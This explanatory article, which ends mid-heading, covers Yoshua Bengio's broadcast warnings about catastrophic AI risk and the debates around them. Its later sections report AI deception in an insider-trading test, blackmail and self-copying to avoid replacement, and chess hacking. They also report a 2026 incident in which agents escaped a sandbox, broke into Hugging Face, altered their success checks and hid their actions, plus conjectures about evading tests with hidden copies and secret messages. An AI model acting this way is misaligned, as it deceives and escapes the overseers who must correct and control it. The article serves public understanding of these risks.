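# Yoshua Bengio's broadcast warnings about catastrophic AI risk, 2023 to 2025

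## Who Bengio is, how he changed his mind, and where he spoke

Yoshua Bengio, born in Paris in 1964, is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT and most other AI systems now in use. For most of his career he thought that AI research was good for science and society. In the first months of 2023 he came to fear that it could end in catastrophe, and he began to explain why on Canadian, British and American radio and television. Later that year the British government chose him to lead the review that became the International AI Safety Report, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI. He has a reputation for speaking calmly and focusing on laws and institutions. Judging whether he deserves it requires reading what he said on air, some of which may no longer be available.

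### The scientist

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, joined by connections of varying strength. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts those strengths until the outputs are right, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Deep learning does this with many layers of units, each feeding the next. The approach was unfashionable when Bengio began research in 1986, and David Remnick, the host of The New Yorker Radio Hour, told listeners in 2023 that most scientists had expected it to fail. In his 2023 blog post *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled working on the hypothesis that a few simple principles, similar to those of physics, might explain intelligence. Anyone who believes that has little reason to expect machines to stop at the human level, but Bengio did not start worrying about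 this until decades later.

He earned his degrees at McGill University, joined the Université de Montréal in 1993 and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where he was scientific director until 2025. Two lines of his work led fairly directly to today's chatbots. In the early 2000s he and his colleagues built a language model that learned to represent each word as a list of numbers, so that what it learned about one word carried over to similar words. In 2014 he helped develop attention, a method for determining which parts of a network's input matter most for the next piece of output. Attention led to the transformer, the design that large language models use.

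In 2018 Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. ACM, the computing society which gives the award, credits Bengio with decades of fundamental research. Journalists call the three men the "godfathers of AI". They no longer agree about where their work is heading. Hinton shares Bengio's fears but LeCun does not, as Bengio pointed out to Remnick.

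His concern with the social effects of AI predates 2023. He worked on the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI development, in 2017 and 2018, led a working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI from 2020 to 2022, and campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. That history came up in a somewhat heated discussion on 1 June 2023, in *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, an episode of the American television and radio news programme Democracy Now! Another guest was Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against racism and sexism in AI systems. She said that women such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had warned for years about harms that were already happening, including false arrests after face-recognition errors, while the mostly white men now talking about the future had paid no attention.

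Bengio called the accusation false and cited the Declaration. He was largely right about himself. On a related point, however, he conceded in his blog post that for most of his career he had not thought about how people might use his research to cause harm, and that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of very capable systems. Petty later said that she had not meant to attack his work. He did not address her complaint about whose warnings get a hearing.

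### The change of mind

The fullest account of how Bengio changed his mind is that same blog post, which he published after testifying to the US Senate in the summer of 2023. It starts with him reading a preprint of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines more capable than people could threaten humanity's existence unless people keep control of them. Bengio followed the argument and accepted that the danger was possible, but he wrote that he had not digested what it meant for his own career, and he went on as before.

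Bengio continued his work for reasons common in his field. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He was confident that society would gain large benefits long before anything dangerous arrived. He also thought that if human-level AI was so distant, it would probably work quite differently from current methods, and that nobody could design safety mechanisms for a machine whose workings were unknown. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, but he did not work on it himself. He was trying to give neural networks what psychologists call "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning as opposed to quick intuition.

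When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures. He found odd cases of incoherent output, which suggested to him that deliberate reasoning was still far off. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than reassured. The system had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, he saw clear progress in reasoning. This was unsettling because, as far as he could tell, the design was much the same, with only more computing power and more or better data. He had argued in his papers that human-like reasoning would need ingredients these systems lacked, so GPT-4 was evidence against his published position.

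Bengio had also spent over two years on a new way of training large networks that might close the remaining gap. He reasoned that if scale alone had done this much and he could see a route to the rest, his old timetable was wrong. He replaced his estimate of "decades to centuries" with 5 to 20 years, at 90% confidence.

In 2023, Bengio came to expect the danger within his students' working lives rather than in the distant future. He had understood the case for worrying about control since 2019, and nothing in his account suggests that he found a better version of it in 2023. With the danger now closer, he started reading the safety literature in earnest and found that nobody yet knew how to make a highly autonomous system reliably controllable.

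Bengio wrote this account some months after the events, and it has the neatness such accounts tend to have. His on-air remarks that June agree with it in outline but are simpler. On Democracy Now! he said that using ChatGPT had triggered the change, and didn't mention the weeks he had spent looking for its faults. Speaking to Remnick, he named ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and said that researchers had expected human-level intelligence in perhaps 50 years, much sooner than "centuries". These differences are small, and to be expected when someone compresses half a year into a minute of radio.

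Bengio is also frank about why he took so long to change his mind. People want to think well of their work, and he wrote that he had been "somehow looking the other way". He made the same point to Remnick to explain why the field as a whole had not seen the danger earlier. This explanation is plausible, and it gives his change of mind some weight, since he was arguing against his own interest and reputation. But it has no bearing on whether he is right, because researchers can have psychological reasons for underrating a risk even if the risk is small. Bengio also acknowledged in the post that biases were probably still affecting his own thinking.

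Bengio's change of mind also affected his plans for his laboratory. The Canadian Press' *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to make applications of the technology* (2023) reported that, after a public debate in June 2023, he said he would redirect his research towards uses of AI that were not dangerous, in areas such as health care and the environment, and towards preventing harm from AI. His feelings were harder to report. The BBC said in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies having used that word. In his post, he also mentions a grandchild, then 20 months old.

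### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Bengio signed two public texts that spring, and interviewers asked him about both. One was the pause letter, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is the MIT professor Max Tegmark. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. On The New Yorker Radio Hour, Remnick described it as a call for all AI producers to stop training their systems. Bengio corrected him, saying that the signatories wanted to halt only the very powerful systems and did not object to the rest of AI research. The pause they proposed would have affected a handful of companies rather than most of the field.

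The first reason Bengio gave for signing was that people might misuse large language models. The models had absorbed a great deal of knowledge about society and human beings, he wrote, and someone could one day use it against democracy, public safety or national security. Turning a harmless-looking model into a malicious one might take only a cleverly worded prompt or some fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small set of examples. Either would cost almost nothing and require less technical skill than building such a system from scratch.

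The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, a researcher Bengio had helped train, had proposed the one-sentence form. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most powerful systems. The sentence commits nobody to any particular action, which helps explain how executives selling AI products could sign it. This also suited Hinton, who thought stopping development was infeasible, as he said in a clip that Democracy Now! played on 1 June. Critics suspected the companies of using the statement as advertising, and complained that talk of extinction distracted from known harms.

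Amy Goodman, who presents Democracy Now!, asked Bengio that day why he had signed a warning about human extinction. He talked about ChatGPT, disinformation that could destabilise democracies, and what a terrorist group or a reckless military might do with a more capable system in a few years. His answer was mostly about catastrophic risk, which is the chance of harm on the scale of a pandemic, a nuclear war or the collapse of democracies, whether or not humanity survives it. Extinction risk, the chance that humanity dies out, is the extreme case of catastrophic risk.

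### Misuse, loss of control, alignment and agents

Four more terms come up in nearly every interview. Misuse is harm caused by people who deliberately use an AI system for bad ends. The terrorists in his answer to Goodman are one example. Another is a scenario he gave to Mannie (2023), in a written interview for the Canadian outlet Global News, in which malicious users of GPT-4, rather than an AI with its own goals, sway voters in an American election.

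An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself to reach a goal. Bengio's example in 2023 was Auto-GPT, a program (he called it an organisation on air) that used ChatGPT to pursue goals rather than just answer questions. A user typed in a goal, and the software set itself smaller goals and could act on the internet to meet them. Bengio told Remnick that such a system might pay people to do things for it. Auto-GPT was mostly a curiosity when it ran on ChatGPT, but Bengio worried about the same kind of program running on an AI smarter than humans.

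That worry is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not choose and people can no longer stop or correct them. Alignment aims to prevent this at the source by making AI systems do what people intend, not just what their instructions literally say. Bengio explained the difficulty on Democracy Now! by comparing AI systems to corporations. Society wants useful goods and services from corporations but cannot dictate that directly, so it lets them maximise profit within the law. This works tolerably, except that companies find loopholes and sometimes influence the laws themselves. An AI system might likewise follow its instructions literally without doing what people intended.

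The comparison suits radio because listeners already know about loopholes. Bengio left implicit that corporations drift even though people inside them can object or resign. The comparison also shows that solving alignment would not prevent misuse, since a perfectly aligned system would do exactly what a terrorist using it intended. Bengio made a related point to Remnick when he imagined that scientists had learnt to build both safe and dangerous AI, and that someone chose the dangerous kind.

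### The broadcasts

A broadcast warning is a statement about AI danger made on radio or television, or in a broadcaster's own podcast. The Global News interview does not count because it appeared only in writing, although Global is a television network. Bengio's earliest confirmed broadcast warning came in an episode of *Front Burner*, the daily news podcast of Canada's public broadcaster, CBC. *AI ‘godfather’ on the tech’s global threat* (2023) was billed as covering the near-term dangers and what it would take for AI to threaten humanity.

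The transcript of the Remnick interview is undated, but WNYC's *David Remnick*, a list of the host's programmes, dates it to Friday 2 June 2023. The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Should We, and Can We, Put the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) is 33 minutes long and also features Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Bengio's part is about 1,500 words in transcript, or some ten minutes. Fifteen months later he was on CBC radio, in The Current's *Does Yoshua Bengio regret helping to create AI?* (2024). CNBC's *Fears around uncontrollable AI are growing* (2025) featured him with Tegmark in a podcast made for the Davos meeting of business and political leaders.

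| Date | Outlet and programme | Country | Length | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2023 | CBC, *Front Burner* | Canada | 29 minutes | Programme note |
| 31 May 2023 | BBC News | United Kingdom | — | Edited quotations |
| 1 June 2023 | Democracy Now! | United States | — | Full transcript |
| 2 June 2023 | WNYC, The New Yorker Radio Hour | United States | 33 minutes, shared with Altman | Full transcript |
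| 5 September 2024 | CBC, The Current | Canada | — | Programme note |
| 4 February 2025 | CNBC, *Beyond the Valley* | United States | 30 minutes 33 seconds, shared with Tegmark | Programme note |
| 16 June 2025 | BBC World Service, *The Interview* | United Kingdom | — | — |

A dash marks an unconfirmed detail. The BBC News date is that of the web page with the disputed headline, so the conversation may have taken place a little earlier. CBC directed *Front Burner* listeners to a page of transcripts, so a full text of that episode may exist.

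The list is mostly radio and podcasts. Democracy Now! is the only entry that is certainly a television programme; CNBC is a television channel, but *Beyond the Valley* is its podcast. No broadcaster's page or transcript has yet confirmed an interview on CBC's *The National*, CTV, TVO, Radio-Canada, *Newsnight*, Channel 4 News, Sky News, CNN, PBS or NBC. This is weak evidence that he did not appear on them, because searches of those outlets have been patchy and short television interviews often leave no written record.

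The gap could distort any judgement of his manner. Half an hour of public radio gives a guest time to qualify what he says, as Bengio did when Remnick passed on Altman's assurance that an AI was very unlikely to escape human control. Before responding, Bengio asked whether Altman had meant current systems or future ones. A four-minute slot on the evening news rarely allows that. The two complete transcripts are also both American, a day apart, and from before Bengio had any part in the safety report. Each outlet warns that its text was prepared in a hurry, and WNYC treats the audio as the authoritative record, so an argument should not depend on a single odd word in either transcript.

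## His argument that AI could cause a catastrophe

The two American interviews of June 2023 contain nearly all of Bengio's argument, though not in order. Neither host asked him to lay it out step by step, so the pieces turn up in answers about regulation, war and climate change. Together they come to five premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, so people can in principle build machines at least as intelligent.
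2. They may do so within years rather than decades.
3. Computers share information far faster than people do, so machines that reach the human level will probably pass it.
4. Instructions do not fully capture what people intend, so a machine smarter than its makers may act against their wishes.
5. One reckless or malicious group with such a machine is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bengio argues here only that AI could cause a catastrophe. His further claim that this possibility obliges people to act depends on how he treats small probabilities.

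The premises do not form a single chain. Misuse does not depend on a failure of alignment, and loss of control requires no villain.

### Whether machines can match people, and how soon

On Democracy Now!, Bengio said that scientists generally regard the brain as a very complicated machine and see no reason people couldn't build one at least as smart. He repeated the point three weeks later in a podcast interview with The Hub, a Canadian online outlet, adding that it was "almost sure" machines would reach that level.

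Few AI researchers dispute this premise, but it shows very little about how long such AI would take to build. Birds showed that heavy things could fly, but people still needed centuries to build an aeroplane. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute and opposed Bengio in a public debate that month, told The Hub that she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years. She doubted the methods of 2023. She argued that people learn by intervening in the world from infancy and that much of what they learn never gets written down, so a model that only reads text cannot pick it up. Bengio partly agreed, telling the same interviewer that the systems had no bodies and still lacked some of the human ability to reason and plan.

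The main dispute is about timing. Bengio argued for a timeline of years, for the same reasons that had changed his own mind. Scaling up AI systems had already achieved more than he expected, and researchers were working on deliberate reasoning, which the systems still lacked. He described the chatbots of 2023 as impulsive machines that answered without thinking first, and whose answers were usually good but sometimes completely wrong.

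Bengio's expectation about deliberate reasoning has held up well. In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he describes a standard stage of training in which a model learns to talk to itself before it answers. He says cautiously that this "looks like" reasoning, and it does much of what he had said older systems could not do.

Bengio's forecasts varied with the setting. In his blog post he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, with 90% confidence. Time reported the same range for AI that outperforms people at all tasks, adding that Hinton had reached it separately. On The New Yorker Radio Hour he gave only the near end, saying that something smarter than humans might arrive "in as few as five years, I don't know". In his written interview with Mannie he allowed anything from a few years to a few decades, and he told The Hub that he would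 worry whether it took three years or thirty.

More recently he has kept the range wide. In a video interview summarised in Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026), he said that AI could perform most human tasks within five years, or that progress could slow as it runs into limits nobody has yet seen. On the podcast Silicon Valley Girl, according to The Singju Post, he argued that current growth curves point to human-level planning much sooner than many people expect. Five years from January 2026 is early 2031, which would make the near end of his forecast two or three years later than it was in 2023. The two forecasts may not be comparable, though, since "most human tasks" is a lower bar than "all tasks". It is too early to say that the 2023 range was wrong, and it will be hard to refute for a long time because it runs to 2043.

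### Ten thousand years of reading

To explain why machines would not stop at the human level, Bengio told Democracy Now! that AI systems could already read the whole internet very quickly, while a person would need 10,000 years of nonstop reading.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 131 million words a year, or 1.3 trillion in 10,000 years. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. Meta reported training the largest versions of LLaMA, a model it released in February 2023, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is about a trillion words, or 8,000 years of reading.

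Bengio's number was therefore about right for a large training set of the time, although a training set is a filtered selection of the internet, not all of it. The number was soon out of date. In April 2024, Meta said it had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which would take the same reader about 86,000 years without sleep.

The number is less clear as evidence of intelligence, because children learn to talk after hearing some tens of millions of words. A machine that needs 10,000 years' worth of text is very fast but learns inefficiently.

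The better support for the premise is an argument that Bengio credited to Hinton. Many copies of one neural network can study different material at the same time and then pool what they learn by exchanging their connection strengths, whereas people have to teach one another through speech or writing, at a few bits per second. Companies already train large models on many machines in this way. A machine as capable as a person would therefore have advantages in speed and breadth from the start. Bengio did not claim to know how far it would surpass people.

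### Companies with loopholes, chatbots with sub-goals

Bengio explained in two ways why a capable machine might do something nobody wanted. One was to compare it with companies, which pursue profit within the law and find loopholes in it. In this comparison, profit corresponds to the goal that engineers give the machine, the law to their instructions, and the public good to what they meant. On The New Yorker Radio Hour, he also called corporations a special kind of intelligence, not quite artificial because there are human beings inside.

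Bengio's comparison of AI to companies that exploit loopholes makes misalignment seem ordinary, since neither malice nor consciousness is needed. It does less to make catastrophe seem likely. Companies have done a great deal of harm, but governments can usually understand what they are doing and catch up with them, because companies rely on human brains and work at roughly human speed. His argument for catastrophe therefore also depends on AI being much smarter than the people supervising it.

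In his interview with Mannie, Bengio gave a darker example. Someone asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and nobody had explained clearly enough what counted as harm. An AI could understand what people want and still not act on it, just as a company's lawyers usually know what a law was for when they look for ways around it. Some might object that any system clever enough to design such a virus would also understand that its users did not want to die, but this objection works only if the danger is misunderstanding. Some of Bengio's remarks in 2023 do suggest that it is. He told Democracy Now! that a machine might understand an instruction "in a different way".

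Bengio also used the example of Auto-GPT, a program that let ChatGPT pursue a typed goal by setting its own sub-goals. The example countered the common reassurance at the time that a chatbot merely produces text, because the text can be a plan. A short program can carry out the plan step by step over the internet and ask the model for the next one. Giving a model agency was easy, and people did it within months of getting the chance. The user chooses the goal but not the sub-goals, and Bengio expected the sub-goals to cause trouble if the underlying model ever became smarter than the user.

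In 2023 there was little evidence of AI doing any of this without human help. According to one story circulating at the time, GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to him about being visually impaired. Mitchell looked into it and told The Hub that a person had typed every prompt, suggested using a hiring site and carried out every action, and that GPT-4 could not access the web. Bengio made the more careful claim that such a system could pay people to do things, but Mitchell's correction shows how much of that scenario was still hypothetical.

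A smart machine also needs the means to do damage, and Bengio's examples were mainly weapons. On Democracy Now! he said that engineers already knew how to combine drones, cameras and face recognition into something that could hunt particular people. He compared giving a superintelligent AI control of weapons to handing guns to children. He also reminded Remnick of the Russian officer who judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a false alarm and did not act on it, and said that a machine in the officer's place might not have shared his sense of right and wrong.

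### LeCun's objection

LeCun thinks this argument mistakes an engineering problem for a threat. At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. The Hub interviewed all four separately beforehand.

LeCun compared AI to turbojets. Nobody could have made a jet engine safe in 1930, because nobody had built one, and people now fly without worrying because engineers put enormous effort into reliability. He said that people will have to build human-level AI deliberately, rather than have it emerge on its own, and will test weaker versions in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that they can switch off. If they cannot make it safe, he said, they will not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars.

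He also denied that intelligence creates a desire to dominate. He argued that baboons and chimpanzees compete for dominance because they evolved as social animals with hierarchies, whereas orangutans do not. He added that the most intelligent people are generally not the ones who want to lead, and that engineers would simply leave the drive to dominate out of AI systems.

Bengio's interviewer, Rudyard Griffiths, asked him why a machine would want to harm anyone. Bengio replied that continuing to exist is a very useful sub-goal for almost any goal, because an agent that has been shut down can't achieve anything. Controlling its surroundings also helps an agent survive and succeed, and that may mean pleasing people or fooling them. A machine could therefore adopt these sub-goals while carrying out a harmless assignment, even if it had no drive to dominate.

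This answers LeCun's point about drives but not his point about testing, because if a machine developed such sub-goals gradually, people might notice them while it was still weak enough to correct. Bengio's main argument against waiting was that societies act slowly, and that decades of warnings about the climate had produced little action.

The disagreement was narrower than the debate's resolution suggests. LeCun called ChatGPT-type chatbots "intrinsically unsafe" and said that scaling them up to human level, if that were possible, would produce an unsafe machine. But he thought it was not possible, and bet that they would disappear within five years in favour of something more controllable. The five years end in mid-2028, less than two years from now, and the leading companies are still building on such models. LeCun's overall view has not changed much. Fortune (2026) reported in January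 that he did not think current systems posed catastrophic risks.

Bengio has become more hopeful about alignment. He told the magazine that three years earlier he had not known how to fix the problem, but that his work at LawZero had made him "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. If he is right, that weakens the fourth premise but not the fifth.

### One group is enough

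Misuse was Bengio's earliest worry about AI. In a January 2016 interview quoted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, he said he was less concerned about computers taking over the world than about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. By 2023 he was worried about far worse misuse, and he thought far more people would be capable of it. Speaking about ChatGPT, he told Remnick that "you just need to give it the right instructions" and that "anybody can do that."

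That is true of using a model but much less true of making one, because training the most powerful systems takes more money and computing power than almost any group has. The premise therefore depends on who can obtain a finished model and how well its safeguards work. Bengio was worried enough about easy access to tell Mannie that the world should provide health care, mental health care and education to everyone, partly so that fewer people would want to destroy it, though he admitted that he did not have the answers.

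LeCun replied to The Hub that bad actors have existed since someone first picked up a bone as a weapon. He argued that well-meaning people will have the more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded, and that social media companies already rely on AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. This is a fair point about propaganda, since a filter that catches most of it prevents most of the harm, but it is much less reassuring about an engineered virus, where the attacker needs to succeed only once. Mitchell accepted that malicious use was the one plausible route to disaster. She doubted that AI offered any uniquely powerful way of destroying humanity, because anyone who tried would have to get past many layers of institutions and technology.

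### Whether future risks distract from present ones

Other critics objected less to Bengio's predictions than to the way talk of future risks drew attention away from present harms. Petty partly made this argument on Democracy Now!, where she cited false arrests, police surveillance of protesters and discrimination in medicine. BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* quoted Sasha Luccioni, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who wanted society to focus on "very concrete harms" such as biased systems, predictive policing and chatbot misinformation rather than on a hypothetical risk of destruction. Nature's editors made the same case that month, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes them calling stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and unconstructive.

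Bengio began his reply to Petty by citing his own record. Besides the Montreal Declaration, he mentioned AI for Humanity, a department he had set up at Mila to work on human rights. This answered the charge that he personally had ignored such problems, but he could still have been drawing attention away from discrimination.

In his other reply, Bengio agreed with Tegmark, who had just said that nobody stops working on cancer because it distracts from strokes. Bengio added that new rules for AI would reduce all the risks together. Earlier in the programme, he had argued that a country with a destabilised democracy would be worse at dealing with the larger dangers. Petty also wanted to collaborate, but she pointed out that people were already dying because of discriminatory algorithms in health care.

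In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings like his distract people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

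Each participant saw five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

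The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests, and a dash marks combinations with no reported estimate.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | — | +0.25* |
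| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the critics were right, the figures in the lower three rows would be negative, but only one is. It comes from Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, whichever headlines they had seen.

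This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but it does not cover everything Petty complained about. Reading five headlines once is very different from months of news coverage. Petty was also talking largely about who had been listened to by the editors who choose guests and the officials who divide up budgets, and the participants were not those people.

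### Experiments on deception and blackmail

In June 2023 Bengio had only reasoning to support the idea that machines would try to preserve themselves and deceive people. Experiments followed fairly soon. At the Bletchley summit that November, a British official presented one by Apollo Research, a London company that studies AI behaviour. Digi24's *Cât de periculoasă poate fi IA când învață să înșele* describes the experiment in detail. The researchers had GPT-4 play a trader at a struggling firm. One simulated colleague passed on secret news of a merger, and another warned that management would be unhappy if anyone caught them trading on inside information. GPT-4 wrote in its notes that not acting seemed riskier than insider trading, and bought the shares. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger, GPT-4 said it had not.

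By 2025 Bengio had more evidence to cite. The programme note for his BBC World Service interview, *Yoshua Bengio* (2025), refers to recent experiments in which AI models deceived and even blackmailed people to preserve themselves. In *HOW TO MAKE AI SAFE*, a magazine essay published the same month, Bengio (2025) described a model that learned it was due for replacement and inserted its code into the computer where its successor would run. He also described models that hacked the computer to win when they were losing at chess.

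*AI can lie, hack and blackmail*, a summary of Bengio's World Economic Forum interview by the Mexican university UDLAP, describes a blackmail case in which a model about to be replaced threatened an engineer. This matches a test that Anthropic published in May 2025. The company gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional firm's emails, which revealed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose him.

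These results support Bengio's claim that self-preservation can appear without anyone asking for it. They are weaker evidence of what AI systems do in ordinary use. Anthropic had designed its test so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, and the experimenters had invented the trader's troubles and the tip. Bengio acknowledged in the essay that the examples so far came from controlled settings and had done no serious damage, though he expected that to change as systems gained more autonomy. Evidence from outside the laboratory was starting to accumulate by then, but it was hard to interpret. Digi24 also reports that a study funded by Britain's AI Security Institute found a fivefold rise in user reports of AI deception between October 2025 and March 2026. Some of that increase may reflect more people using AI agents and knowing what to look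 for.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers and employed Luccioni in 2023. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* reports that the company disclosed a major breach on 16 July, and that five days later OpenAI said two of its own advanced models were responsible. The models had got out of a sandbox during an evaluation, reached the internet and broken in.

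Bengio called it a wake-up call on LinkedIn, and said that controlled tests had been showing the same willingness to cheat and deceive for months. On 11 September he published a longer explanation, presented as a set of hypotheses. It starts from the way companies train their models:

- A model first learns to imitate human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, and survival and control over one's own life are common themes, so the model may pick up those patterns too.
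- It then learns by trial and error, as training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Afterwards it goes on acting as if the rewards were still coming.
- Some of the reward is for getting tasks done and some is for behaving in ways that human raters approve of. Approval is a vague target, and a model can earn it by flattering raters or by keeping them in the dark.
- Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at reaching goals will tend towards them without being told to.

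TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026) summarises the rest of his explanation. An agent might, for example, have a precise goal, such as winning a hacking competition, but only general instructions about good conduct. If it was trained to maximise reward, it may then look for a reading of the rules that lets it win. In the break-in, the agents found out how to alter the files and programs that decided whether they had succeeded. In their private reasoning, they described this as a way to understand the scoring system and hide their actions better. Bengio suggests that they cooperated because their goals overlapped. Some gave up their own expected reward to help others. This would make sense if their training had rewarded group success, but OpenAI has not published the details.

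This explanation is essentially the company analogy, with the hacking competition in place of profit and the conduct rules in place of the law. It improves on his 2023 account because it doesn't depend on the machine misunderstanding anyone. But it remains untested. He infers the training from the models' behaviour, and outsiders cannot check how OpenAI trained them.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objected to how he talked about the incident. In reply to his LinkedIn post, she argued that blaming the AI as a reckless agent excuses the reckless company behind it. In her view, software has no purposes beyond the specifications, incentives and tests its developers chose, so deceptive behaviour is evidence of poor safety work, not of a will emerging in the machine. She feared that talk of what models "want" would lead governments to fund technical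 research when they should be making companies liable.

In his September post, Bengio partly addresses Dignum's criticism. He explains that "seek" and "try" are shorthand, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight, and that he does not mean to excuse developers, whose choices produced the behaviour. They still differ in emphasis, as Dignum proposes testing duties, incident reporting and liability, while Bengio wants both governance and a different training method because he thinks that correcting one bad behaviour at a time will never end.

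The break-in showed that the gap between instructions and intentions can cause real damage with existing systems, before anyone has built the superintelligence Bengio warned about in 2023. It also weakened LeCun's reassurance about sandboxes, since the agents were in one. The group whose lack of care was enough to cause the damage was one of the best-funded AI laboratories in the world, not a terrorist cell or a rogue army. The economist Joshua Gans had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. Gans (2026), in *It's worse*, wrote that he had been persuaded the evidence was now here by an analysis of the incident from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety.

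OpenAI could still identify its agents and move to contain them, so this was not a full loss of control, in which nobody can stop or correct the system. Bengio expects more capable agents to be harder to catch. They might behave better when they detect a test, hide copies of themselves on other machines, or pass secret messages inside innocent-looking text. Researchers have already seen models change their behaviour under evaluation, but Bengio says the hidden copies and secret messages are still conjecture.

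## How he speaks about uncertainty and small probabilities

In that September post, Bengio kept what researchers had observed apart from what he was only guessing. Habits like this have helped to earn him a reputation for being measured. But people can say wild things in a calm voice, so a fair test has to look at the wording. A reader can check four features in a transcript:

- He says how unsure he is.
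- He limits the claim, for instance to future systems or to certain conditions.
- He acknowledges that informed people disagree with him.
- He does not predict certain doom.

Bengio treats uncertainty about what will happen with AI as a reason for strict laws.

### The Altman exchange

On The New Yorker Radio Hour, Remnick asked Bengio about an AI that became sentient, rewrote its own code and broke free of human control, as if in a horror film. Altman had just told Remnick that this was very unlikely. Bengio asked whether Altman had meant current or future systems. Remnick said current ones, and Bengio agreed with Altman. He said there was "a real risk" only when Remnick asked about the future, and immediately added that it was one "we don't understand well enough". As evidence, he mentioned that "my friend Yann LeCun" said one thing while Hinton and Bengio himself said the opposite. He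 did not discuss sentience or the comparison to a horror film.

Bengio is similarly cautious in the rest of the interview. He calls the risk "non-negligible", and nearly every harm he mentions comes with a "could" or a "may". He offers nuclear arms control as a model for AI treaties but adds that it is not exactly the same thing. His most lurid example, in which Putin uses AI to destroy Western Europe, begins with "let's say". The caution is appropriate in all four cases, but it makes him vague. Remnick asks twice for a specific bad outcome, and Bengio describes how a dangerous system might arise but not what it would do to anyone.

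On Democracy Now! Bengio said it was "very likely" that people would eventually be able to build machines smarter than themselves, and most of his uncertainty was about what would happen next. Someone who shares Mitchell's scepticism about such machines will therefore find him less modest than he sounds.

That programme also played a clip of Hinton, who talked about the idea that AI "might wipe us all out" and compared it to nuclear weapons. He sounded more alarming than Bengio did that day because he named the outcome, which Bengio prefers to call "catastrophic for humanity". He was no more confident than Bengio, though, and said "maybe" three times and "might" twice in the clip. Tegmark differed more clearly from Bengio, telling the same audience that people could lose total control of their society within a few years and that other issues would cease to matter "once we're all extinct".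 Bengio concluded that there was "enough danger and enough uncertainty" to deserve more attention. He wanted regulators who could change their rules quickly, because nobody knew precisely how things would go wrong.

### Fermi's ten per cent

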